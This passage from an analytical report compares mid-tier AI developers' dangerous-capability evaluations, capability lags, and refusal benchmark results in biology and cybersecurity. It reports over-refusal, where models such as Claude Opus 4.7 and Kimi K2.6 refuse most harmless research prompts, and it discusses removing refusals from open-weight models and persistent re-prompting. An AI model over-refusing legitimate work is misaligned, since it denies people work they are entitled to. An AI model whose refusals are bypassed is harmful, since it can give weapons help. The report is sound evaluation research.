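Amazon's launch report for Nova 2 says that Nemesys and METR assessed Pro as well, and that Nova 2 was below the weapons and AI research thresholds. The report gives no dangerous capability scores for Pro and doesn't mention the radiological finding, although it describes the weapons assessments as continuing. The public learned of that finding when the detailed paper on Lite came out in January 2026, about eight weeks after customers got access to the model.

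Amazon promised similar reports on other Nova models once they became generally available, so this promise didn't cover Pro while it was in preview. Amazon doesn't appear to have published a report on Pro since. Some customers could use Pro during the preview, because Amazon gave early access to users of Nova Forge, its service for building customised versions of Nova.

The reviews' findings also may not apply to models customised through Nova Forge, which lets customers start from partly trained versions of a Nova model and mix in their own data. A customised version might refuse less, or know more about a hazardous subject, than the model Nemesys studied. Amazon says it trains its models to resist malicious fine-tuning, but neither Nova paper reports a test of that protection.

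The reviewed models are also becoming less relevant. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Amazon was retiring most of its main Nova models, including Premier, to concentrate on a single frontier model. That model appears to be Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December. *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) gives its size as 1.1 trillion parameters. Amazon designed Ergo for software engineering and long autonomous tasks. These abilities are closest to those needed for cyberattacks, where Nova had no named outside reviewer, and for AI research, where METR relied on Amazon's transcripts.

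Amazon offers Ergo's weights for download on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. After the radiological finding, Amazon could add filters and monitoring to Lite because customers used it through Amazon's servers. It can't do the same for copies of Ergo that people run on their own computers.

The change does let outsiders test Ergo without asking Amazon for transcripts. Amazon's framework also commits the company to publishing information about Ergo's evaluation in connection with the launch. If a detailed paper takes as long as the one on Lite did, it will appear in late January 2027.

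## How far behind are these models, and does that make them safe?

The radiological finding about Nova 2.0 Lite concerns only one model. A reasonable general argument for spending scarce testing effort elsewhere is that a weaker model adds little danger when stronger ones already exist.

### The case that leaving them out does no harm

Someone who wants help breaking into a company's network will use the most capable model they can get. If they can already download Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Mistral model that is worse at hacking gives them nothing new. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other models. On this argument, a trailing model's marginal risk is close to zero.

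Kimi K3 is a better comparison than GPT-6 because OpenAI can monitor and ban its users, while Moonshot can't control copies that people run themselves. In September 2026, Epoch AI put Kimi K3 at 157.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many general benchmarks, and Mistral Medium 3.5, the newest Mistral model in the data, at 142.5. An attacker who chose the Mistral model over Kimi K3 would give up a lot of ability.

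The other half of the argument is that testers would learn little. Models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. If Mistral Medium 3.5 has the same general score as a leading model from early 2025, it is probably about as good at hacking and virology as that model was. Testers have already measured the leading models from that period, so METR could spend a week or two testing Mistral's model and get a result it could have predicted.

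The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, where an attacker chooses the tool, and much weaker for accidents. If a bank lets an Amazon model operate its payment system and the model does something destructive, the existence of a better OpenAI model doesn't reduce the damage.

A model's marginal risk also depends on what other models can already do. The British and American institutes found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses. That lowers the marginal risk of Mistral's model without making the model any safer. Every developer except the leading one can argue that its model adds little risk, whatever the model can do.

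The defence also depends on the trailing model being weaker at the dangerous task and no more likely to help with it, and somebody has to check both.

### How long is the lag?

Epoch AI set the ECI scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. A gap in points therefore converts to time as follows:

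$$\text{lag in months} \approx 12 \times \frac{\text{gap in points}}{14}$$

By the formula, a 20-point gap is about 17 months. The gap is the difference between the model's score and Epoch AI's trend line for leading models on the day the model came out. A more direct method is to look up when a leading model first reached the same score. The table gives both estimates.

| Developer | Newest model with a score in September 2026 | ECI (90% interval) | First leading model to score as high | Lag by dates | Lag by formula |
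|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Medium 3.5, April 2026 | 142.5 (139.7–145.3) | o1, December 2024 | 16 months | 15 months |
| Microsoft | Phi-4, December 2024 | 131.0 (125.3–132.4) | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3 months | 8 months |
| Amazon | Nova Pro, December 2024 | 123.9 (111.1–126.6) | GPT-4, March 2023 | 21 months | 14 months |
| Cohere | None | – | – | – | – |
| IBM | None | – | – | – | – |

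The two methods agree for Mistral but differ widely for Microsoft and Amazon, because the best score didn't rise steadily before September 2024. It gained less than 4 points in the 15 months after GPT-4 came out, and then o1-mini beat the previous record by more than 6 points. The formula therefore understates the lag of Amazon's Nova Pro, whose score is in the range the record crossed slowly, and overstates the lag of Microsoft's Phi-4, whose score is in the range o1-mini jumped over.

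Nova Pro's lag is also very uncertain. At the top of its interval, the first leading model to match it would be GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, and the lag would be eight months instead of 21.

Mistral has enough scored models to show a trend, and its lag has been growing. By the date method, Mistral Large 2 was about three and a half months behind in July 2024, Medium 3 was eight months behind in May 2025, and Medium 3.5 was 16 months behind a year later. Mistral's best score rose by about 15 points between July 2024 and April 2026, or 8.5 points a year. That rate would have kept pace with the leaders before September 2024 but not after.

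Mistral Large 4 may have reversed this. It came out after Epoch AI compiled the table, but the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has scored it on the Intelligence Index, another combined measure of general ability. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) gives Large 4's score as 26, which put it tenth of 23 models. Artificial Analysis gives Medium 3.5 a score of 5. Those points don't convert into ECI points, but the improvement is clearly large.

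The same index can roughly substitute for Cohere's missing ECI score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026), Command A+ scored 37 in May 2026, level with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, which has an ECI of 143.0. If Command A+ would have about the same ECI, Cohere was 15 to 16 months behind the leaders, much like Mistral with Medium 3.5.

Amazon's Nova 2 Pro scored 36 on version 4.0 of the index. If Command A+'s 37 comes from the same version, the two models are about equal. Amazon reached that level in December 2025, when the leaders were about 12 points ahead on the ECI, so it was about ten months behind. Judging Amazon by Nova Pro, a two-year-old model, would make it look much further behind.

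For IBM there isn't even a rough substitute. Epoch AI's list of models includes Cohere's Command A and three of Amazon's early Nova models, but none of IBM's Granite models. Granite's small size suggests a long lag but doesn't justify a specific estimate.

None of these lags is accurate to the month. Epoch AI re-estimates its scores as results come in, and Mistral Medium 3's score has moved from 135.3 in the September data to 133 on Epoch AI's page *Mistral Medium 3*. A two-point change equals nearly two months of progress. The lags are also measured at each model's release date. By early December 2026, Epoch AI's trend line was 26 points above Medium 3.5, or 22 months of progress.

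### The leading open-weight models are closer

A model's lag on general benchmarks might not match its lag on a dangerous capability. In July 2026, UK AISI measured the lag in hacking directly and found that the leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

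This result comes from two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI tested no Mistral model in the study, so the finding that open-weight models are four to seven months behind doesn't cover Mistral. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 came out within four days of each other, but DeepSeek's model scored nearly 7 points higher on the ECI, equivalent to about six months of progress.

AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or reverse-engineering a compiled program. The easiest tasks are suited to someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest require at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months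 older.

The models did less well on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months older and had not itself been a leader in hacking. AISI gives these results less weight because they come from only a few networks. It is also hard to tell whether a model got stuck because it didn't know how to take the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

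AISI cares about the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models can carry out an attack, their developers can watch for it, and companies can use the same models to find and fix their weak points. Once an open-weight model catches up, anyone can run the attack in private. Four months is very little time for a hospital or a small manufacturer to replace old software.

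These results support the marginal-risk argument fairly well. In mid-2026, an attacker who wanted a model without supervision had better choices than Mistral, at least for hacking. But AISI says readers can't draw conclusions about other capabilities from its results, so they don't show that the Chinese models are also better at virology.

### A trailing model can still pass a fixed threshold

A model that lags behind the leading models can still be dangerous, because the leaders keep improving while the threshold for danger stays fixed. If the leaders passed that threshold two years ago, a model 16 months behind them has passed it too.

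Virology is the clearest example of a model trailing the leaders but still outscoring the average expert. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), Nova Premier scored 30%, compared with 43.8% for o3 and an average of 22.1% for the virologists.

That comparison holds only if Amazon and SecureBio gave the same test in the same way, and Krishna and colleagues don't specify the answer format or the set of questions. An easier format, such as multiple choice, would raise the model's score. Amazon probably didn't use one, because Nova 1.0 Pro scored 15%, and random guessing among four or five options would score 20 to 25%.

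Which questions Amazon used could matter more. If it used all 322, the 95% margin of error on Premier's score is about 5 points, and the score is well above the virologists' average. If it left out the questions with images, only 101 remain. The virologists' average on those is almost the same, at 21.1%, but the margin of error grows to 9 points, so Premier's lead could be luck. Premier probably did better than the average virologist, but that isn't certain.

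Claude Opus 4 is another point of comparison, because Anthropic switched on stricter protections for it in May 2025. Epoch AI gives Opus 4 an ECI of 143.0. None of the five firms has a model above that in the September data, but Mistral Medium 3.5 scores half a point lower, and the two models' intervals overlap almost completely. Mistral reached that level 11 months after Anthropic.

Models without an ECI score make the list longer. Judging by the Intelligence Index, Command A+ and Nova 2 Pro appear to be about level with Opus 4. Mistral Large 4 has very probably passed Opus 4, since it is much stronger than Medium 3.5. Two other American developers outside the usual group of test subjects have also matched or passed Opus 4. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is ahead by a tenth of a point, which is effectively a tie, while the start-up Thinking Machines has two models clearly ahead, Inkling at 148.7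 and Inkling-Small at 150.2.

Matching Opus 4's general score doesn't prove that a model is equally dangerous. Anthropic based its decision on tests related to weapons, and Opus 4 may be better at biology than its general score suggests, because it scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few dangerous-pathogen questions it didn't refuse in SecureBio's testing. Anthropic was also being cautious, since it hadn't shown that Opus 4 was dangerous but couldn't rule it out.

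Still, Anthropic had to do a lot of testing to reach even that uncertain conclusion, and then it added protections. Mistral released a model with about the same general score for anyone to download. Mistral should at least be able to explain why Anthropic's worry doesn't apply to its own model, and it can't do that by citing a general score.

GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 with an ECI of 158.7. If Mistral's lag stayed at 16 months, Mistral would reach that score around August 2027. If its scores kept rising by 8.5 points a year from Medium 3.5, it would take until early 2028. Large 4 may well bring both dates forward.

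### Do high test scores mean real help?

The best counterargument is that beating virologists on a written test may not matter much, because making a virus takes steady hands, working equipment and a feel for what healthy cells look like. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with that kind of work.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups, one that could use AI models and one that had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, both groups used harmless materials to attempt a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the core set of tasks.

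Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but this fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

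This is strong evidence against the simplest fear, that a chatbot which outscores virologists can turn a beginner into a virologist over a summer. It applies better to the mid-tier firms' models than to the leaders'. A result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about GPT-6, but Mistral Medium 3.5 and Command A+ are roughly as capable as the models available then, so they probably wouldn't have helped these beginners much either.

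The trial can't rule out a smaller effect that would still be worrying. Because so few people finished, the 95% margin on the difference between the groups is about 7.5 percentage points either way. Even if AI had raised the true completion rate from 6.6% to nearly 13%, the trial might have missed it, and an increase that large would matter if many people were trying.

Hong and colleagues also had no group of people with laboratory experience. The VCT's questions are about what went wrong with an experiment, and the answers are most useful to someone who can run the experiment again properly. A beginner who has contaminated the cells may not notice the problem. A graduate student who wanted to cause harm might gain much more from the same model.

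The UK AI Security Institute's protocol study and the Nemesys study of Nova 2.0 Lite both found that AI helped people write better plans. Together with the trial, they suggest that AI helped beginners plan lab work long before it helped them much in doing it. Hacking doesn't require a person to do the hands-on work, because a model can type the commands itself.

### When does a general score predict a dangerous one?

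If general scores predicted dangerous capabilities accurately, testers could skip most of the trailing models with a clear conscience. Epoch AI already makes predictions of this kind for ordinary benchmarks. It fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, which gives the score to expect from a model with a given ECI. A simple curve of this type is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-d)}}$$

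Here *C* is the model's ECI, *d* is the ECI at which a model would get half the questions right, and *a* is the steepness of the curve.

The same kind of curve can also be fitted to VCT scores. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 134.3 and scored 33.6%, and o3 has an ECI of 147.1 and scored 43.8%. A curve through those two points has *a* at about 0.034 and *d* at about 154.4. It predicts 54% for GPT-5.5, close to the 52.0% that SecureBio measured.

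The curve is much less accurate for Amazon. It predicts 26% for Nova Pro, but Amazon measured 15%. Some of the difference could come from Nova Pro's uncertain ECI or from the way Amazon ran the test, but even the bottom of the ECI interval gives 19%. The curve is based on models by OpenAI and Anthropic, and a firm that trains on different data may produce a model that is worse or better at virology with the same general score.

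For Mistral Medium 3.5, the curve predicts about 40%. Subtracting 11 points, the size of the error for Nova Pro, leaves 29%, which is still above the virologists' average. This is a reason to test the model, even though the claim that general scores predict dangerous ones is meant to show that testing Mistral is unnecessary. The model probably outperforms most virologists if that claim is right, and nobody knows how it would do if the claim is wrong.

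Autonomous AI research is different. In METR's June 2025 data, time horizons rise with the ECI, from about two minutes for Qwen2-72B (ECI 125) to 92 minutes for o3 (ECI 147). DeepSeek's models, with ECIs of up to 142, reach at most 31 minutes. Mistral Medium 3.5 would fall between the best DeepSeek model and o3 on the ECI, so its time horizon on those tasks should be roughly 30 to 90 minutes.

That range is wide, but even at five times its upper end, the model would manage only tasks of less than eight hours. Amazon sets its threshold at replacing a company's research staff, and the model would still be far from that. METR can reasonably skip a model like this.

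A general score is good enough when the result it predicts is so far below the threshold that a large error wouldn't change the answer. That is true of autonomous research for most mid-tier models, but not of virology, where Nova Premier's results were already close to those of experts in 2025.

Hacking is somewhere in between. GLM-5.2 has an ECI of 152.0, between Opus 4.5 at 150.0 and Opus 4.6 at 155.0, and AISI found that it matched one of them on the simulated network and the other on short tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro has almost the same ECI as Opus 4.5 and matched it on short tasks, but did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which has a lower ECI. For these two models, the general ECI score predicted performance well on short tasks and less well on long network attacks.

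The general score, ECI, can also miss a sudden change. AISI says GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen since it began testing in 2023. But GPT-5.5's ECI was only about 2 points above that of GPT-5.4, released seven weeks earlier, which is the usual pace. AISI says the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

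Specialised training most directly weakens the link between a model's ECI and its ability in a particular field. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field. Alibaba built Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for programming and reported that it matched GPT-4o at writing code, but its ECI is 119, about ten points lower than GPT-4o's. The ECI therefore probably understates how well the model could write an exploit.

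The Intelligence Index can also understate how far behind a model is. Command A+ ranks as high as it does partly because it is cautious. On one of the index's tests, it scored 86% for not making things up, the best of any model, but answered only 9% of the questions correctly. In science and coding, the skills that matter most for weapons and hacking, it trailed models with similar overall scores, so Cohere's lag in those skills is probably longer than 16 months.

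A tester deciding which of these models to examine could therefore start with what each firm trained its model to do. Cohere's emphasis on reliable answers for businesses is reassuring, but Mistral's emphasis on cybersecurity is less so. Large 4 ranks higher for hacking than for general ability, though Maier notes that this is partly because rival models refused one of the tests. For biology, SecureBio's index uses the same method as the ECI, so a model that scored much higher on it than its ECI predicts would be easy to spot.

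Amazon's Ergo should be near the top of that tester's list, even if its general score is middling, because anyone can download it and it specialises in the skills a hacker would want.

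## Can a weaker model that refuses less be the more dangerous one?

General scores describe what a model can do. Someone who wants help with a weapon gets only as much of that ability as the refusals and filters let through, so a ranking by capability may put the wrong model at the top. A simple way to combine the two is

$$\text{help delivered} \approx \text{capability} \times \text{share of harmful requests answered}$$

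A strong model might have a capability of 0.60 and answer 10% of harmful requests, while a weak one has a capability of 0.30 and answers 65%. These numbers are illustrative, although Amazon's Nova Premier did answer 65% of Nemesys's 120 biology prompts directly.

$$\text{strong: } 0.60 \times 0.10 = 0.06 \qquad \text{weak: } 0.30 \times 0.65 \approx 0.20$$

The weak model delivers about three times as much help, because it is half as capable but answers 6.5 times as often.

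### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The formula treats half an answer as half as dangerous as a whole one. A half-correct plan for growing a virus may produce nothing at all. Suppose that only capability above some minimum *m* counts:

$$\text{help delivered} \approx (\text{capability} - m) \times \text{share answered}$$

With *m* at 0.10, the weak model still delivers more than the strong one, 0.13 compared with 0.05. With *m* at 0.40, the weak model delivers nothing and the strong model delivers 0.02. The strong model delivers more once *m* is above about 0.25. Nobody knows the minimum for a real weapon, and it surely differs between a beginner and a trained biologist.

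A determined user also asks again. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts at the strong model would produce an answer 65% of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Real refusals are more consistent than that. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), SecureBio's refusal test, gave each model every prompt ten times. Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 5% of the dangerous prompts on average. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, fewer than one of the 398 prompts would have been answered in four or more of the ten runs, but 22 were. Opus 4.8's answers were concentrated on particular prompts, and repeating the others gains little. The test didn't cover rewording or long conversations, where persistence may work better, though the developer of a hosted model can also notice a persistent user and close the account.

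Refusal training is often easy to reverse, as UK AISI notes, so the share of requests an open-weight model answers can approach one whatever the developer intended. At a share of one, the weak model in the example would deliver 0.30.

This partly undermines the argument against ranking models by capability. If a skilled attacker can remove the refusals from any downloadable model, capability alone determines which of those models is most dangerous. Refusal rates still matter for hosted models such as Nova, and for people who use an open-weight model without modifying it. For Mistral's downloadable models or Amazon's Ergo, a capability test is a better guide to the worst case than a refusal rate.

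### Mistral's refusals in BioTIER

SecureBio's announcement of BioTIER named only four of the ten developers. The full paper names all ten, including Mistral but not Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft or IBM.

Each model gave 3,980 responses to the 398 dangerous prompts, without tools or follow-up questions. Unless a filter had blocked the response, three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voted on whether it contained what the user had asked for. A response that did so but added a warning was not counted as a refusal. The three judges agreed in about 96% of cases.

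Mistral Large 3, Medium 3.1 and Medium 3.5 refused between 9.1% and 10.2% of the dangerous prompts. Across all models, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The effect of safeguards is easier to see when comparing models of similar general ability. Mistral Medium 3.5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are within half a point of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the dangerous prompts, Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%, and Medium 3.5 refused about 10%. Medium 3.5 answered roughly nine times as many as Opus 4.

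A rough calculation suggests that Medium 3.5 may give more help with dangerous requests than GPT-5.5, a clearly stronger model. It multiplies a model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) by the share of BioTIER's dangerous prompts that the model doesn't refuse. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT and refused 67.2% of the BioTIER prompts in May 2026, which gives 0.52 × 0.33, or 0.17. Medium 3.5 has no published VCT score, but its general ability suggests about 40%, which gives 0.40 × 0.90, or 0.36. The lower estimate of 29% gives 0.26. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the BioTIER test in July, GPT-5.5 refused only 52.3%, which raises its result to 0.25, almost level with the lower result for Medium 3.5.

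These products combine two different sets of questions, and one of the four inputs, the VCT score for Medium 3.5, is a guess. The calculation also ignores any minimum level of capability, and a minimum would favour GPT-5.5.

BioTIER also gives good reason to think that Mistral's permissiveness changes little. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts. Marshall and colleagues could raise that total only to 388 by combining models, and they reached it with six. Mistral's models can thus add at most nine answers to what DeepSeek already provides. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has a higher ECI than Medium 3.5, also refused fewer than 30% of the prompts. An attacker who wants a capable, permissive model has little reason to prefer Mistral's unless its answers are better, and BioTIER doesn't grade answer quality.

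SecureBio concludes that even the most robust safeguards on closed models offer little practical security as long as capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving funded BioTIER, and several AI firms helped with the development costs. Marshall and colleagues don't name the firms, but write that no funder influenced the prompts or the analysis.

### Amazon's refusals in RefusalBench

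The best public comparison for Amazon is *RefusalBench*, by Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026). They wrote 15 prompts that any well-designed safeguard should block. Each asks for practical help in making something more harmful and has no defensive or medical purpose. They ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models.

Amazon's Nova Pro refused seven of its 75 attempts (9.3%, 95% interval 4.6% to 18.0%), and Mistral Large 3 refused one (1.3%). All four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 each refused all 75.

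Fifteen prompts are few, but a gap between 9% and 100% is too large to be due to chance. The gap doesn't cleanly separate leading developers from the rest, however, because OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused 10.7% of the time, hardly more than Nova Pro. A firm may apply its strictest safeguards only to its most capable models, which is sensible if the smaller ones are too weak to give dangerous help. That reasoning could also apply to Nova Pro, which scored 15% on the VCT in Amazon's own test, below the average virologist, but not to Nova Premier, which scored twice as high.

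Weidener and colleagues also tested how much the operator's instructions affect refusals. Using 36 ordinary research prompts, a third of them harmless, they told the models to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop a harmful biological agent. Nova Pro's refusals rose from under 1% to 86.7%, and Mistral Large 3's rose to 35.6%. A company that builds a product on Nova can therefore make it far stricter, but this instruction also made it refuse harmless prompts. Nova Pro must have refused at least 36 of its 60 attempts at them, because the total is too high to come from the riskier prompts alone.

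Kimi K2.6's results are a reason to be cautious about all these percentages. It refused every harmful prompt here but fewer than 30% of BioTIER's. The two teams used different prompts and may have accessed the model through different hosts, whose filters could have caused the gap.

Weidener and colleagues work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and name no outside funder. They wrote mainly for researchers who want AI models to run protein-design software, a group with good reason to dislike refusals.

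### AILuminate and the other safety grades

AILuminate covers Mistral and Microsoft, though mostly through models from 2024. According to MLCommons, the official test uses 12,000 private prompts per language, or about 1,000 for each of the 12 hazards if the prompts are split evenly. A system's grade depends on how its rate of unacceptable answers compares with a reference built from two small open-weight models that did well on the test.

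In its English results, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rates Mistral Large "Fair" on its own and "Good" with output moderation, and rates Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE "Very Good". "Fair" means more than 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as the reference, and "Very Good" means fewer than half as many, so Mistral Large without moderation must have given at least three times as many unacceptable answers as Phi.

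Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives later, slightly better grades for Mistral Large: "good" without guardrails and "very good" with them. Microsoft's Phi 4 also received "very good". In a separate MLCommons test with deliberate attacks, nearly every system did worse, but MLCommons identified the systems only by number.

Microsoft's good grades aren't fully independent, because its staff sat on the working group that developed the benchmark, alongside academics and experts from Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). The overall grade also covers so many other hazards that it may be a poor measure of weapons risk.

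Amazon, Cohere and IBM have no grades in these results. They don't appear to have opted out, since the opt-out list MLCommons published with the French results names only models from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia.

IBM's Granite 4.0 Small and Cohere's Command R Plus do appear in HELM Safety, another series that Stanford HAI reports. It covers social bias, self-harm, harassment and similar problems. Most recent models score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, which is too close together to infer much about weapons.

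Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security services, made the more dramatic claim that two Mistral vision models were 18 to 40 times more likely than rivals to produce dangerous weapons information, according to Davies in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*.

The table puts the comparable results together, with Anthropic and OpenAI for reference.

| Developer | Dangerous biology prompts refused, Marshall and colleagues | Harmful biology prompts refused, Weidener and colleagues | General safety grade in English, MLCommons |
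|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 9.1–10.2% (three models) | 1.3% (Large 3) | Fair (Large 24.11); Good with moderation |
| Amazon | – | 9.3% (Nova Pro) | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | Very Good (Phi 3.5 MoE); Good (Phi 3.5 Mini) |
| Cohere | – | – | – |
| IBM | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | 28.1–96.4% (several models) | 100% (four models) | Very Good (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| OpenAI | 67.2% (GPT-5.5, May) | 100% (GPT-5.5); 10.7% (GPT-5.4 Mini) | Good (GPT-4o) |

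Cohere has a small role in RefusalBench as a judge. Its Command R+ was one of three models that graded the answers to the main set of research prompts.

### What strict refusal costs

A model that refused every prompt would score perfectly on the dangerous ones but be useless to a biologist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more of BioTIER's dangerous prompts than any other model, but it also refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones, mostly on subjects close to dangerous ones, such as how pathogens evolve. Most of the 52 models tested, including Mistral's, answered nearly all the harmless prompts.

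Weidener and colleagues found that some models refuse harmless requests much more often than BioTIER's results suggest. Their main set has 141 research prompts in groups of three. Each group asks for the same kind of protein-design work on a harmless human protein, on a protein from a risky organism, and on one from an organism or toxin under the tightest controls. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless versions and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.4%, and Nova Pro refused none. BioTIER's harmless prompts are shorter and more conceptual, which probably explains the difference. Scientists designing drugs may run into the safeguards every day, even though students with textbook questions will rarely notice them.

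To measure whether a model refuses the right things, Weidener and colleagues subtract one refusal rate from the other:

$$J = \text{share of high-risk prompts refused} - \text{share of harmless prompts refused}$$

Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79 (0.817 − 0.030). Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model, but its *J* was only 0.04 because it refused nearly all the harmless prompts too. Mistral Large 3 and Nova Pro scored about 0.01 or less because they refused almost nothing. By this measure, a model that refuses nearly everything is almost as poor at telling dangerous requests from safe ones as a model that answers nearly everything. The measure isn't neutral, though, because even the high-risk prompts described legitimate research, and a model could reasonably answer some of them.

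Stricter safeguards can also block more harmless prompts without adding protection. Claude Opus 4.5 already refused all the high-risk prompts, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on that, but it refused more than twice as many harmless ones.

Many safeguards may react more to alarming words than to the danger of the task. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that nearly every set-up it tested refused legitimate research tasks full of words such as "pathogen" more often than tasks with a hidden hazard. Models that refused more of the legitimate tasks also refused more of the hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91). LatchBio concludes that wording triggers both kinds of refusal. It sells software to biologists, so it has an interest in the result.

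Security work has the same problem. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's tasks, and most of those involved reverse engineering, which defenders use to find out what malware does. Refusals in a hacking test can also make a capable model look weak and move a more permissive model up the ranking.

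## What does Mistral Large 4 show about the gap?

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model that finds security flaws much faster than earlier systems, but gave access only to selected partners, which excluded most European banks. By May, Mistral was discussing its own security model with some of those banks, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access*. Mistral was already helping bank customers find flaws with AI and wanted a ready-made product it could sell more widely. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Mistral declined to comment. BNP Paribas was reportedly one of the banks, according to heise's *European answer to Mythos*, but it and Mistral announced nothing concrete about security work when they extended their partnership.

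Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, also made the political argument to a French parliamentary hearing that letting Mythos scan the French military's source code would create an "irreparable dependency". He called the discussion of Mythos "fear-mongering" and said that models from Mistral and from American and Chinese firms could already detect vulnerabilities.

Mistral was therefore working hard on one of the three areas that dangerous capability tests cover, while its general scores were falling further behind the leaders'. General scores are least reliable for firms that specialise like this.

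### The October results

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on its own servers on 6 October 2026 and released the weights for download on 29 October. The preview had a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* (Franzen, 2026) reported that training took roughly two months. By the estimate given earlier, that would put the model at about twice the European threshold. It is unclear whether Large 4 was developed from the product for banks.

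Mistral announced all the results below, but it didn't produce all of them.

| Test | Preview, 6 October | Release, 29 October | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | Top five of all models | 51% | Artificial Analysis |
| CyberGym-E2E, one part of that index | 82% | 79% | Artificial Analysis |
| Cybench | 93% | – | Mistral credits no outside tester |
| Refusal of malicious cyber requests | 95% | 96.6% | Mistral |

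Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Cyber Index in September to help companies choose a model for defending their software. IBM, one of the five mid-tier firms, advised on its scope and method. The index combines three tests:

- CWE-Bench has 120 tasks. The model learns what kind of weakness to look for in a real open-source project, finds the flaw and fixes it without breaking anything else.
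- In DeepsecBench, the model searches the code of open-source applications, and the grader compares its findings with a list that experts have verified.
- CyberGym-E2E uses 131 projects written in C or C++. The model has to find a memory-safety flaw, which is a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, then reproduce the flaw and patch it.

The results support Mistral's claim to be good at this work. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026), written after Artificial Analysis revised its tests, reaches the same conclusion but also reports weaknesses in Large 4's programming.

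Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called Large 4 "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding", according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. But two Chinese models are ahead of it on the Cyber Index chart that Mistral published the same day: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. Large 4 has a clear lead over Beam, from the American firm Reflection AI, which scored 34%.

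The Cybench result is also impressive but hard to interpret. Large 4 solved 37 of the 40 challenges, while the best models in 2024 couldn't solve any that had taken human teams longer than 11 minutes. But Cybench has been public since then, so Large 4's training data may include some of the solutions. Cybench is also the only one of these tests that requires the model to break into something, and the only one for which Mistral names no outside tester.

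### How refusals change the ranking

Mistral called the preview's 82% on CyberGym-E2E the highest score of any model. It also explained that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused to do the task. A score on a test like this is the product of two things:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of tasks attempted} \times \text{success rate on those attempted}$$

Neither factor can exceed 100%, so a score of 82% means that both were at least 82%. A score near zero is much less informative, because a model that refuses nearly every task will score low no matter how many it would have solved.

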